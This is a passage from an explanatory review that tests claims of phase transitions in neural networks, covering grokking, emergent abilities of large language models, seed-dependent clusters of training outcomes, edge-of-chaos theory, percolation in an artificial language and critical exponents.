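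The Binder cumulant has a related weakness. For a magnet, symmetry determines where zero is, but the contrast is zero when five directions have half the variance, and the number five is a choice. Bi and colleagues say that only the crossings matter for such a quantity, not the values 0 and 2/3, but shifting the zero also changes the curves. If the contrast follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the cumulant is 0.17. Adding 1 to every value raises it to 0.43, although the runs are the same. I would want to see the crossing survive such a shift.

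Finally, they could not extract stable exponents. Estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared. Doubling p would cut the width of the transition by about 30% at the low end of that range and by almost 90% at the high end. One attempt to put all the curves on a single master curve fitted so well that they suspected overfitting. Without stable exponents, we can't tell whether grokking belongs to a universality class. The results do make a simple, quickly saturating crossover unlikely over the range tested, which a single training curve could not have shown.

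Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did obtain an exponent in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, also using p as the size but with training time as the control parameter. They ran a two-layer network 350 times across seven values of p and measured how much the time to reach 50 per cent test accuracy varied between runs. The relative spread shrank roughly as p^(−0.71), which gives an exponent of ν ≈ 1.4. Rescaling the accuracy curves with a similar value put them on a common curve.

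This fit is cleaner than the one Bi and colleagues obtained, but it measures how consistent the timing is between runs. Each run used a different random selection of sums, and larger selections differ less from one another in relative terms, so averaging could explain some of the narrowing. Chen, Wang and colleagues did not fit a crossover for comparison. Their order parameter, the total squared size of the weights, also stays above zero on both sides of the change.

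### Droplets, glass and barriers

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) makes the strongest theoretical case for a first-order transition. In one of its two tasks, the target is a linear function of the input plus a cubic correction. The order parameter is the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and the direction that determines the target. At first, all the units fluctuate around zero overlap and the network learns mainly the linear part. Past a threshold, some units jump to an overlap near 1 while the rest stay around zero, and the network starts to learn the cubic part.

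They compare this mixed state to vapour being compressed, where droplets form and more of the vapour turns to liquid as the volume shrinks. In a finite-size test, they scaled up the network's width, the number of inputs and the amount of data together, and the onset got sharper near the same level of training noise, 0.18.

For modular addition with p = 401, their equations give a mixed state between noise levels of 0.227 and 0.175, over which the error falls by about 30 per cent.

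Rubin and colleagues describe networks in equilibrium, with noise, data or width as the control parameter instead of training time. Their derivation replaces the training examples with an average over all possible inputs. They acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. However, their experiments with limited data show the same internal changes alongside such a gap.

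On their account, the missing second peak in Bi and colleagues' data may not rule out coexistence. In the mixed state, every network contains both kinds of unit. Different runs could then have similar proportions of each, and measurements of whole networks would form a single peak across runs. The way to look for this sort of coexistence is to plot the distribution over individual units.

Other researchers explain the delay without a phase transition. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that grokking resembles the relaxation of glass, which gets stuck in a disordered arrangement as it cools and then moves slowly towards equilibrium. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), they treated the training loss as energy and used entropy to measure how many settings of the weights give a particular result. Settings that generalise far outnumber those that only memorise, and the number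 of available settings does not fall sharply between the two. Training still stays among the memorising settings for a long time.

*How to explain grokking* (2024) also attributes the delay to slow relaxation, but adds a bottleneck. The network has to pass through a small set of intermediate settings, at a rate proportional to e^(−ΔF/T), where ΔF is the height of the free-energy barrier and T is the effective temperature of training. More training data leaves fewer settings that merely memorise, which lowers the barrier. If the barrier falls by 2.3T, the wait becomes ten times shorter. Zhang and colleagues' finding that the available settings do not collapse seems to count against a bottleneck, so the two slow-relaxation accounts also conflict with each other.

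Bi and colleagues think that shared crossings and sharpening fit a transition better than general slowness. But slowness could also produce a boundary when training steps are limited, because runs with less data might need more than 40,000 steps. Repeating the finer sweep with many more steps, such as ten times as many, would help distinguish these explanations. The boundary should stay near 0.42 if it reflects the networks' final state, but move to smaller fractions if slowness causes it.

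### Claims from too few sizes

Several recent papers use the term "phase transition" on much thinner evidence. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Samuel Anderson (2026) compared two Llama language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, as they reasoned step by step. On legal problems, the number of directions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation in their internal states fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. On science problems it hardly changed, from 237 to 235. Anderson calls the legal result "crystallization" and a phase transition. But two points can't show whether a change is abrupt, since a steady decline and a sudden drop could both pass through them. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so they differ in more than size. He would need models of several intermediate sizes from one release to tell whether the drop is even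 steep.

Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, tracked a measure of sparsity from layer to layer. In a 30-billion-parameter model it jumped from about 0.69 to 0.90 around 42 per cent of the way through the layers, and in an 11-billion-parameter model it jumped from about 0.63 to 0.81. They state a finite-size scaling formula as a hypothesis but do not fit it. The models come from different families and were trained differently, so the larger jump in the larger model may have nothing to do with size. Fitting the formula would require models of several sizes from one family, all trained in the same way, and a check that the jump takes up a smaller fraction of the depth as model size increases.

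*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* relies on one model with 3.6 million parameters, trained to write Shakespeare-like text letter by letter. Several measures of its vocabulary changed at about the same time, as real words replaced fragments. This agreement makes a fluke in any one measure less likely. But the measures all describe the same model's text, so they can't replace a comparison across model sizes.

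Testing networks of many sizes is not enough to tell a phase transition from a steep curve if the analysis needs all the sizes to produce a single estimate. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) trained networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. He let large training updates spill over to other parameters and measured how far the cascades spread. The largest cascade grew as N^D, where N is the number of parameters. D, which is estimated by comparing the sizes, rose from about 0.90 before the networks learned the task to 1.20 afterwards. The task has only four possible inputs, which were used for both training and testing, so these networks could not show delayed generalisation. However, Wang reports the same pattern for modular addition in a companion study.

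Calculating D requires all eight network sizes at once, so Wang can't compare D between small and large networks to check whether its rise gets sharper with size. He would need a second quantity that he can measure in each network separately, with enough runs at each size to see whether the curves for different sizes cross.

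## Are the sudden gains of larger language models phase transitions?

The best-known claims of sudden change in AI come from comparing language models of different sizes. Model size is the control parameter in these comparisons, so a test for a phase transition would need a second quantity to serve as the size of the system. Without one, the comparisons are not finite-size scaling, although they resemble it.

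### The 2022 claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted scores on eight tasks for five families of models against training computation on a logarithmic axis. Scores stay near the level of guessing across several model sizes and then climb well above it. The standard example is three-digit addition, where GPT-3's score rose from under 1 per cent to 8 and then 80 per cent in successively larger versions.

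Wei and colleagues also called this pattern a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. Their definition has no order parameter or infinite limit. They made the idea of an emergent ability concrete, although McKenzie credits them with making the phase-transition idea "concrete and rigorous".

The size at which an ability appears also varies between families of models. On one set of arithmetic problems, scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance while much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because PaLM's training data was better. This variation doesn't rule out a phase transition, since different magnets lose their magnetism at different temperatures. But physicists can relate a magnet's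 critical temperature to the strength of the coupling between its spins, and Wei and colleagues had no such formula for the size at which a model learns to add.

Wei and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. But in their appendix, they found that on six tasks the loss on the correct answers fell with model size even among small models whose scores were no better than guessing. They acknowledged this improvement but pointed out that it did not explain the jumps in score or predict where they would occur.

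### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jump often comes from how researchers choose to score the models. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

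| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model that cuts its errors from five tokens per answer to one has improved steadily, but someone who counts only fully correct answers sees it go from hopeless to fairly competent.

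Schaeffer and colleagues combined this with a scaling law. If the loss per token is (N₀/N)^α for a model with N parameters, the chance of getting all k tokens of an answer right is

A = exp(−k·(N₀/N)^α).

This formula can reproduce the addition scores. Choosing the constants to give 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion makes α about 0.93. The formula then gives 0.6 per cent at 6 billion, which agrees with the reported scores of under 1 per cent, and 49 per cent at 50 billion, a size that nobody tested. The three scores are therefore compatible with a curve that has no threshold. This is weak support, because two of the scores were used to set the constants. The value of α is also puzzling, because it means that doubling the model nearly halves its loss on these digits, while the loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly.

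The formula also allows a version of the size test, with the answer length, k, as the size of the system. Making answers ten times as long moves the curve to models about 12 times as large, but the curve keeps its shape on a logarithmic axis. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes a 27-fold increase in model size for any answer length. Because the rise never gets narrower relative to its position, it is a crossover rather than a phase transition.

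Multiple-choice tests have an even sharper cut-off, because a model gets the point only if it assigns the right option the highest probability. If the wrong option with the highest probability is at 0.27, raising the right option from 0.26 to 0.28 changes the score from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by scoring the same GPT-3 answers to arithmetic problems in two ways. The share of long answers that were entirely correct jumped with model size, while the average number of wrong tokens fell steadily. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. Short tests can easily miss such low accuracy, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of getting all 100 questions wrong in a 100-question test. However, they tested only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so they could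 have missed a jump in that range.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. Over 92 per cent of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those rules. Their experiment with small image networks is more convincing. The networks' reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the researchers made an ability seem to appear suddenly by counting only the images that a network reconstructed to within a chosen error.

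Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper more cautiously concludes that some claimed emergent abilities are probably artefacts, and it explicitly leaves open the possibility that others are real.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

A smooth score can be misleading too. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, give the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit off by one, so a digit-by-digit measure scores them equally, although 22 misses the true answer, 21, by 1 and 11 misses it by 10. A model could earn partial credit on such a measure by learning which first digits are common, without getting better at adding. This is a good objection to counting wrong digits, but it doesn't explain away the improving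 loss that Wei and colleagues found in small models.

Lubana and colleagues want a stricter definition of emergence, in which several tasks suddenly improve together because the model has learned some structure that the tasks share, such as the grammar of a language. Researchers would then need an order parameter that measures this structure. Lubana and colleagues later built a phase-transition model of this kind for a small artificial language.

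Some continuous measures also change abruptly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and plotted their scores against training loss instead of size. On eight of twelve tasks, the scores improved from the start. On the other four, exam questions and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, the scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. For the exam questions, the probability of the correct option, a continuous measure, followed the same pattern.

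Du and colleagues also found a problem with the Brier score, a continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps in LaMDA's performance disappear. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option a probability of a quarter scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by spreading its probability evenly, without any knowledge of the answers. In Du and colleagues' models, the Brier score improved before the bend but was still no better than 0.75. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement might have the same cause.

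The scores in this experiment climb gradually after the bend, without a jump. The bend could still mark a continuous transition, like the one in a magnet at Tc, but it should then sharpen as the system grows. Results from all three model sizes fell on the same curve, so a 21-fold increase in the number of parameters did not visibly sharpen the bend. If the training loss is the control parameter and the number of parameters is the system size, this counts against a phase transition, unless the bend was already as sharp as the measurements could show.

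The plots also suggest that model size is not the essential variable. According to the scaling law, a model can reach a loss of 2.2 by being larger or by training on more data. Du and colleagues mention that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the English exam questions after training on more and better-filtered text.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), researchers trained BERT several times from different starting points, and each time the training loss itself fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and accuracy on grammar tests rose soon afterwards. When the researchers penalised this attention pattern throughout training, the grammatical ability did not develop, which is good evidence that the ability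 depended on the pattern.

Chen and colleagues use "phase transition" for any sharp break in a curve, and they place the break where the slope changes most. Even very smooth curves have such a point unless they are straight, so their formula can date a change without showing that it was abrupt. The evidence of abruptness is the steep fall in the loss. But that fall happens over training time in a network of fixed size, so it doesn't show whether a larger network would change more sharply, or what the curve would look like with model size on the horizontal axis.

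Some tasks are impossible for a small network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that needs a minimum number of layers, with harder versions needing more, and presents it as a counterexample to the mirage argument. It is a fair counterexample to the claim that every sudden gain comes from the scoring. But the minimum number of layers is a limit on what a single network can compute. Unlike a phase transition, it exists in small networks and does not depend on the collective behaviour of many parts.

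### Training the same model many times

Most plots of emergent abilities show one training run at each size, because large models are expensive to train. The result of a run also depends on its random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. To measure how much the seed matters, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each size (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025).

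At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some runs solving the longer problems and others failing. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks got larger, but a gradual rise can produce a jump in the most common score. Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score zero, and the share of successes at four sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. The average score rises evenly, from 18 to 36 to 54 to 72 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90 per cent between the second and third sizes. Someone who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump too, but the size at which it appears will depend on chance.

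To check whether the clusters came from the scoring rule, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. The clusters remained, which counts against the view that continuous scores always reveal smooth progress. The results also count against the idea that each ability appears at a fixed size. Successful runs first appeared in networks with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, which were much smaller than the networks in which most runs succeeded.

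They found similar clusters in a language model, although their method was less direct. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones, and trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions, rather than training many models from scratch. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent exam questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10 per cent, some runs scored near zero and others scored 25 per cent or more. With over 20 per cent, all runs scored around 25 per cent or better.

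A model would score 25 per cent on four-option questions by guessing, so the two clusters mostly separate runs that had relearned to answer in the right format from runs that had not. A 1.5-billion-parameter version avoided the low cluster at the 10 per cent mixture. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but it also went through the training data five times, while the smaller model did so twice, so extra training may explain some of the difference.

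In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied complete training runs of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, or snapshots, from throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. They tested simple abilities such as copying a string and continuing a numbered list. Another test required the model to predict "Mary" after "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to".

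In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct next token stayed low for a long time, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1 per cent of training. Its timing varied widely between seeds, and some of the small models never learned to copy the string. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did, and larger models learned earlier on average. The timing is random in that it depends on the seed, but it may still be predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used an earlier change in one attention head to predict when each of 30 small transformers would learn to continue repeated patterns.

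Baherwani and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the checkpoint after the jump, changing nothing else. This produced most of the missing ability. The earlier model could already do the rest of the task and mainly failed to attend to the right positions. For copying, the important heads included a pair like the one in the induction mechanism.

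This is the best evidence that some of these jumps are real changes inside a model, but it has limits. The researchers selected the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the test. Copying is also mostly a matter of finding the text to copy, while writing a proof or a program requires much more. Baherwani and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to such abilities or to models above a billion parameters.

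Each jump is also specific to one prompt in one training run. The same model learned different examples of the copying task at different times, so its average score on a long test would rise more gradually than its score on a single question. Averaging over seeds smooths the curve further. Baherwani and colleagues think their results support an earlier hypothesis that models learn many separate skills abruptly, and that these small jumps add up to what looks like a smooth scaling law. On this view, Wei and Schaeffer were both partly right, because the same model's score can change abruptly on one question and smoothly on average.

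### Do two clusters mean a first-order transition?

The two clusters look like the two peaks at a first-order transition. In a small magnet below Tc, changing the field shifts the share of measurements near each peak but hardly moves the peaks. In the networks, adding data or parameters similarly raises the share of runs in the successful cluster.

For a magnet, the range of fields in which both peaks appear narrows as the number of spins grows. The equivalent test for a language model would fix an ability and a training recipe, vary the amount of data, and repeat the experiment at several model sizes. At a first-order transition, the range of data amounts in which some runs succeed and others fail should shrink towards zero as the models get larger. Zhao and colleagues varied both data and size with Qwen, but two sizes are too few to measure such a trend, and they did not report how wide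 the mixed range was.

Baherwani and colleagues came a little closer with artificial data. They trained transformers to predict the next state of a row of cells, where each cell's new value depends on the current values of that cell and its two neighbours. As the rows grew from 4 to 256 cells, the loss curves changed from smooth to abrupt, with a longer plateau before the drop. With 512 cells, the networks learned nothing in 10,000 steps unless the researchers steered their attention towards the right cells, and then they learned almost at once. This is a kind of sharpening with size, but the researchers measured the length of the plateau, not the width of the drop relative to it. Fewer of the longer rows also fit in each training step, so row length was not the only thing that changed.

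Waiting times offer a simpler explanation for the clusters. A radioactive atom decays abruptly at a random moment, so a sample contains only decayed and undecayed atoms, but this is not a phase transition. A network might similarly have the same small chance of finding the right attention pattern at every training step. In that case, 39 per cent of runs would succeed if the average wait were twice the length of training, 63 per cent if it were equal to the length of training, and 95 per cent if it were a third of that length. Larger models that find the pattern sooner would then succeed more often, as the Pythia models did.

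If the waiting-time explanation is right, failed runs would eventually succeed with more training. This explanation fits the Pythia results better than the addition results, because Zhao and colleagues trained their addition networks until they had converged on the training data. But the failed addition runs might still have succeeded with more training, since networks that grok also fit their training data long before they generalise.

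Another possibility is that the training data support two different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. On new sentences where the two rules gave different answers, the scores of three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70 per cent. With six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. The larger networks applied a rule consistently, but the seed determined which one. Some runs still learned the wrong rule when all the sentences meant to teach a rule favoured the correct one. In a case like this, longer training might never merge the clusters, and the failed runs would have learned a different rule instead of learning the correct one too slowly.

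## Which predictions from physics have been tested on neural networks?

Researchers have mostly used the physics of phase transitions to classify changes they had already seen. Predicting something about a network and then measuring it is a harder test. The best examples of this concern untrained networks, for which the theory is nearly exact, and a small artificial language that the researchers designed.

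### Signals in a random network

A network starts training with random weights. Each layer transforms the output of the one before it, so a hundred layers can make the input unrecognisable before training begins. In 2016, Ben Poole and colleagues used mean-field theory to work out when this happens. In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues then worked out what it implies for training.

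Each layer in the model has N units. Each unit adds a constant called a bias to its weighted inputs and applies a function φ, such as tanh, to the total. The weights and biases are random, with variances σw²/N and σb². The control parameters are σw² and σb². As N goes to infinity, sums over the units converge to their averages, so one can calculate how the signals from two different inputs change from layer to layer.

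The outcome depends on one factor,

χ = σw² × (average of φ′(z)²),

where φ′ is the slope of φ and the average runs over the totals z that typically reach a unit. Each layer multiplies a small squared distance between the two signals by χ. For tanh with no biases and σw² below 1, the signals fade towards zero, where the slope of tanh is 1, so χ is simply σw².

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and any two inputs eventually produce the same signal. If χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, and even nearly identical inputs eventually produce different signals. The order parameter is 1 minus the correlation between the two signals after many layers. It is zero in the ordered phase and grows from zero without a jump in the chaotic phase, so the transition is continuous. Researchers call the boundary, χ = 1, the edge of chaos.

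The same factor determines whether gradients shrink or grow. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if a weight changed slightly, and training uses it to adjust that weight. The calculation runs backwards from the output, and each layer multiplies the typical squared gradient by χ. Over 100 layers, a χ of 0.9 shrinks the squared gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, a χ of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a χ of 1.1 makes it about 14,000 times larger. The early layers barely learn when χ is 0.9, and their updates are far too large when it is 1.1.

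### A limit on depth

Schoenholz and colleagues also calculated a depth ξ over which information about the similarity of two inputs fades by a factor of e (about 2.7). In the ordered phase, ξ is −1/ln χ, which is 9.5 layers when χ is 0.9 and 99.5 when χ is 0.99. At the edge of chaos, ξ becomes infinite. They predicted that a network can learn only if its depth is not much larger than ξ.

To test this, Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 300 layers, and with σw² between 1 and 4, to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Networks learned if they had fewer than about 6ξ layers, which is 57 layers when χ is 0.9 and about 600 when χ is 0.99. The limit followed the predicted curve for both data sets, two training methods and several lengths of training. The researchers found the factor of six experimentally and could not explain it.

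Their experiments with dropout are better evidence, because they test whether the depth ξ limits training or only the size of the gradients matters. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. According to the theory, even a tiny amount removes the critical point, because two copies of the same input pass through different sets of units and never produce identical signals. ξ then stays finite everywhere, although gradient size can still be stable. In the experiments, even 1 per cent dropout limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ correctly predicted which networks would learn. If only gradient size mattered, very deep networks should still have learned.

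In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) extended the theory to convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of an image. They trained plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers. If the limit of 6ξ holds at that depth, χ has to be within about 0.0006 of 1 for the network to be trainable.

Setting χ to 1 was not enough for good results, because χ is only an average and the signal can still shrink or grow in particular directions. Xiao and colleagues therefore used orthogonal weights, which preserve the length of a signal. Networks with their first version of these weights fitted the training images, but accuracy on new images fell as the networks got deeper. A possible reason, based on the theory, was that spatial detail fades with depth even at the critical point. With a modified version that preserved this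 detail, they trained networks of 10,000 layers without this loss of accuracy.

### Why this tuning matters less now

Earlier extremely deep networks had relied on residual connections and normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to modify the signal, not replace it. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang, 2017) uses the theory to show that, with residual connections, signals and gradients change more slowly than exponentially with depth, and often only as a power of depth. For example, a squared gradient that grows as the square of the depth increases a million-fold over 1,000 layers, whereas a χ of 1.1 would increase it by a factor of more than 10⁴¹. Residual networks stay near the boundary without precise tuning, although Yang found that the best starting variances still depend on depth.

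Normalisation rescales signals to a standard size during training, which also makes the starting weights less important. Practical networks commonly use both techniques, so the theory is most accurate for a kind of network that few people now need to train.

A network at the edge of chaos may still fail to learn. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025) trained tanh networks with 300 layers of 300 units. Networks along most of the edge performed poorly, except where the biases were very small. With a bias variance of about 0.006, the networks failed to learn MNIST at any weight variance tested. Schoenholz and colleagues had trained deep networks with a larger bias variance, 0.05, so differences in training settings may explain part of this failure.

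### Networks of finite width

The boundary at χ = 1 is exact only for infinitely wide networks. At finite width, some calculations found no shift in the boundary, while simulations such as those in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) found that smaller networks needed larger weights to reach the transition.

Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, traced the disagreement to the difference between an average network and a typical one. If each layer multiplies the squared distance between two signals by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average over many networks stays the same, but an increase followed by a decrease multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 100 layers, the squared distance in a typical network has fallen to about 60 per cent of its starting value, while a few networks with many increases keep the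 average from falling. Preserving distances in a typical network therefore requires slightly larger weights than preserving the average.

For tanh networks of width N with a bias variance of 0.05, Caesar calculated that the critical σw² rises by about 8/N. At width 64 the predicted shift was 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14. At widths of 256 and above, the prediction and simulations agreed within the statistical error. Earlier simulations had shown the direction of the shift, but the formula for its size was new.

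The correction made little difference to learning. Caesar trained networks with 96 layers of 64 units on MNIST. Their average accuracy was 90.3 per cent when they started on the corrected boundary and 89.3 per cent when they started on the infinite-width boundary, a difference within the error. Networks whose starting weights were set by a standard rule reached 71.3 per cent. Most of the improvement over that rule came from choosing a good point on the boundary and adjusting the first layer.

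### Percolation and an artificial language

Lubana and colleagues used percolation theory, another part of physics, to predict when a transformer would learn to combine words that it had never seen together. The theory describes how clusters form as random links are added to a graph. The clusters stay small and separate until the number of links passes a critical value, after which one giant cluster connects a substantial share of the graph.

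The graph links each entity, such as "man" or "lawyer", to the properties it is paired with in the training data, such as "walk" or "stoic". Suppose the data contain walking men, walking lawyers and stoic men, but no stoic lawyers. The chain lawyer–walk–man–stoic still connects "lawyer" with "stoic", so a model could infer that the pair is acceptable. No chain connects "lawyer" with "telephone" or "ring", which belong to a separate cluster.

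The critical number of links follows from a branching argument. Let there be E entities and K properties, and let each possible link exist with probability p. An entity has about pK properties, and each of those leads to about pE other entities. Two steps along the graph therefore multiply the number of entities reached by about p²EK, which plays the same role as the branching number z in Huberman and Hogg's trees. A giant cluster appears when this number passes 1. The critical probability is 1/√(EK), and the graph then has

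p × EK = √(EK)

links. With 900 entities and 2,500 properties, that is about 1,500 links out of 2.25 million possible ones. An entity needs fewer than two links on average.

Lubana and colleagues tested the idea on a language with a simple grammar and rules about which words can go together. The standard version of the language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. They trained a small transformer to write sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences around given words. Each training step used new examples, so the model had little chance to memorise whole sentences.

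The transformer wrote grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps, and after about 1,000 it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Its score for matching entities with descriptive properties stayed close to 10 per cent, the result of guessing among ten classes, until roughly 10,000 steps, then climbed steadily to 30 to 35 per cent. Lubana and colleagues estimated that memorised pairs could account for 20 per cent at most, so the model must have been generalising to new pairs.

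If this last change is a percolation transition, the number of steps needed to reach it should be proportional to √(EK), so quadrupling the number of descriptive properties, K, should double that number. When the researchers varied K and divided the training time by √K, the points where the curves began to rise lined up, as predicted. The exponent for K stayed at 0.5 when they repeated the experiment with 1,800 entities.

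After seeing that extra properties delayed the change, Lubana and colleagues proposed percolation to explain the delay. They then checked the exponent by replotting the same results, so this was not quite a prediction made in advance. But the exponent of one half comes from graph theory, and they did not adjust it to fit the runs.

The model also predicts how the transition moves better than it predicts where the transition occurs. In the standard version, a giant cluster needs only about 4,000 links. The transformer had probably been trained on far more pairs than that by step 10,000, so having enough links in the data cannot be the whole explanation. A percolation transition should also become narrower relative to its threshold as the graph grows, but Lubana and colleagues found that the curves kept nearly the same shape in larger languages.

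The ability to unscramble sentences with descriptive properties is harder to explain. It also appeared later in languages with more properties, but the delay grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties meant an eightfold wait. With 1,800 entities the exponent rose to nearly 2, so the same increase in properties would make the wait nearly 16 times as long. Lubana and colleagues suspect that learning to unscramble interacts with other things the model is learning, but have no formula for it. Even with full knowledge of the language, they could predict when the model would learn a general rule but not when it would learn to use that rule in a particular task.

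### Do networks share critical exponents with matter?

If a network belongs to a known universality class, physicists can predict its critical exponents from experiments or calculations on a completely different system.

*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to the edge of chaos, treating depth as time. Once two signals become identical at some layer, they stay identical in every later layer. Physicists call a state that a system can enter but never leave an absorbing state. The end of an epidemic is another example, since a disease cannot spread again once nobody has it.

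For infinitely wide, fully connected networks, Tamai and colleagues derived the same exponents as in the mean-field theory of absorbing transitions. These exponents hold for several smooth activation functions φ, including tanh, but not for the widely used ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Convolutional networks with a finite number of channels should behave differently, because their units interact only with neighbours and random fluctuations matter. Tamai and colleagues argued that these networks belong to the directed percolation class, which also describes activity that spreads between neighbours and can die out.

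The classes make very different predictions about the order parameter at the critical point.

| Network | Fall in the order parameter when depth increases tenfold |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh, infinitely wide | 10-fold |
| Fully connected, ReLU, infinitely wide | 100-fold |
| Convolutional, two-dimensional | 2.8-fold |
| Convolutional, one-dimensional | 1.4-fold |

Tamai and colleagues simulated convolutional networks with different weight variances and rescaled the results using the known exponents of directed percolation. The rescaled results fell roughly on a common curve, with a better fit in two dimensions than in one. They chose the critical weight variance that made the curves coincide and did not estimate the exponents independently. The results fit directed percolation, but this is a weaker test than measuring the critical point and then the exponents.

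Ghavasieh and colleagues later measured "avalanches" in random tanh networks. An avalanche is a run of layers in which the signal stays stronger than it was at the input. Its duration is the number of layers, and its size is the total excess strength. They estimated from about four million avalanches, in networks of several widths, that the probability of an avalanche falls as its size to the power −1.34 and as its duration to the power −1.53. The exponents for Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet as its magnetisation changes in small jumps, are about −1.33 and −1.50. Ghavasieh and colleagues had also tuned the weights, choosing the variances that gave the straightest lines on a logarithmic plot.

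A random walk can explain these numbers. The logarithm of the signal strength goes up or down by a random amount at each layer, and the excursions of a random walk without drift have exponents of 4/3 for size and 3/2 for duration. Caesar makes the same point about the distance between two signals. The match with Barkhausen noise is therefore weak evidence that networks and magnets share a mechanism. Ghavasieh and colleagues also studied residual networks and found exponents closer to mean-field directed percolation, but those power laws were less clean.

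Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, made a more clearly falsifiable prediction, that changing the activation function φ can move a network from one universality class to another. He designed two activation functions, predicted different exponents for them, and confirmed both predictions in simulations of signal strength. One closely resembles tanh near zero, so its exponents were already known.

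The other function, which was supposed to give the new class, has no real value for some inputs. Near zero, its square is approximately 10⁻²⁰ + 0.001x + x², which is negative for x between about −0.001 and 0. Typical values of x in the simulation were around 0.00001 in size, so about half of them fell in that range. Ghavasieh therefore tested the mathematics of the equation, but not a network that anyone could build with that function.

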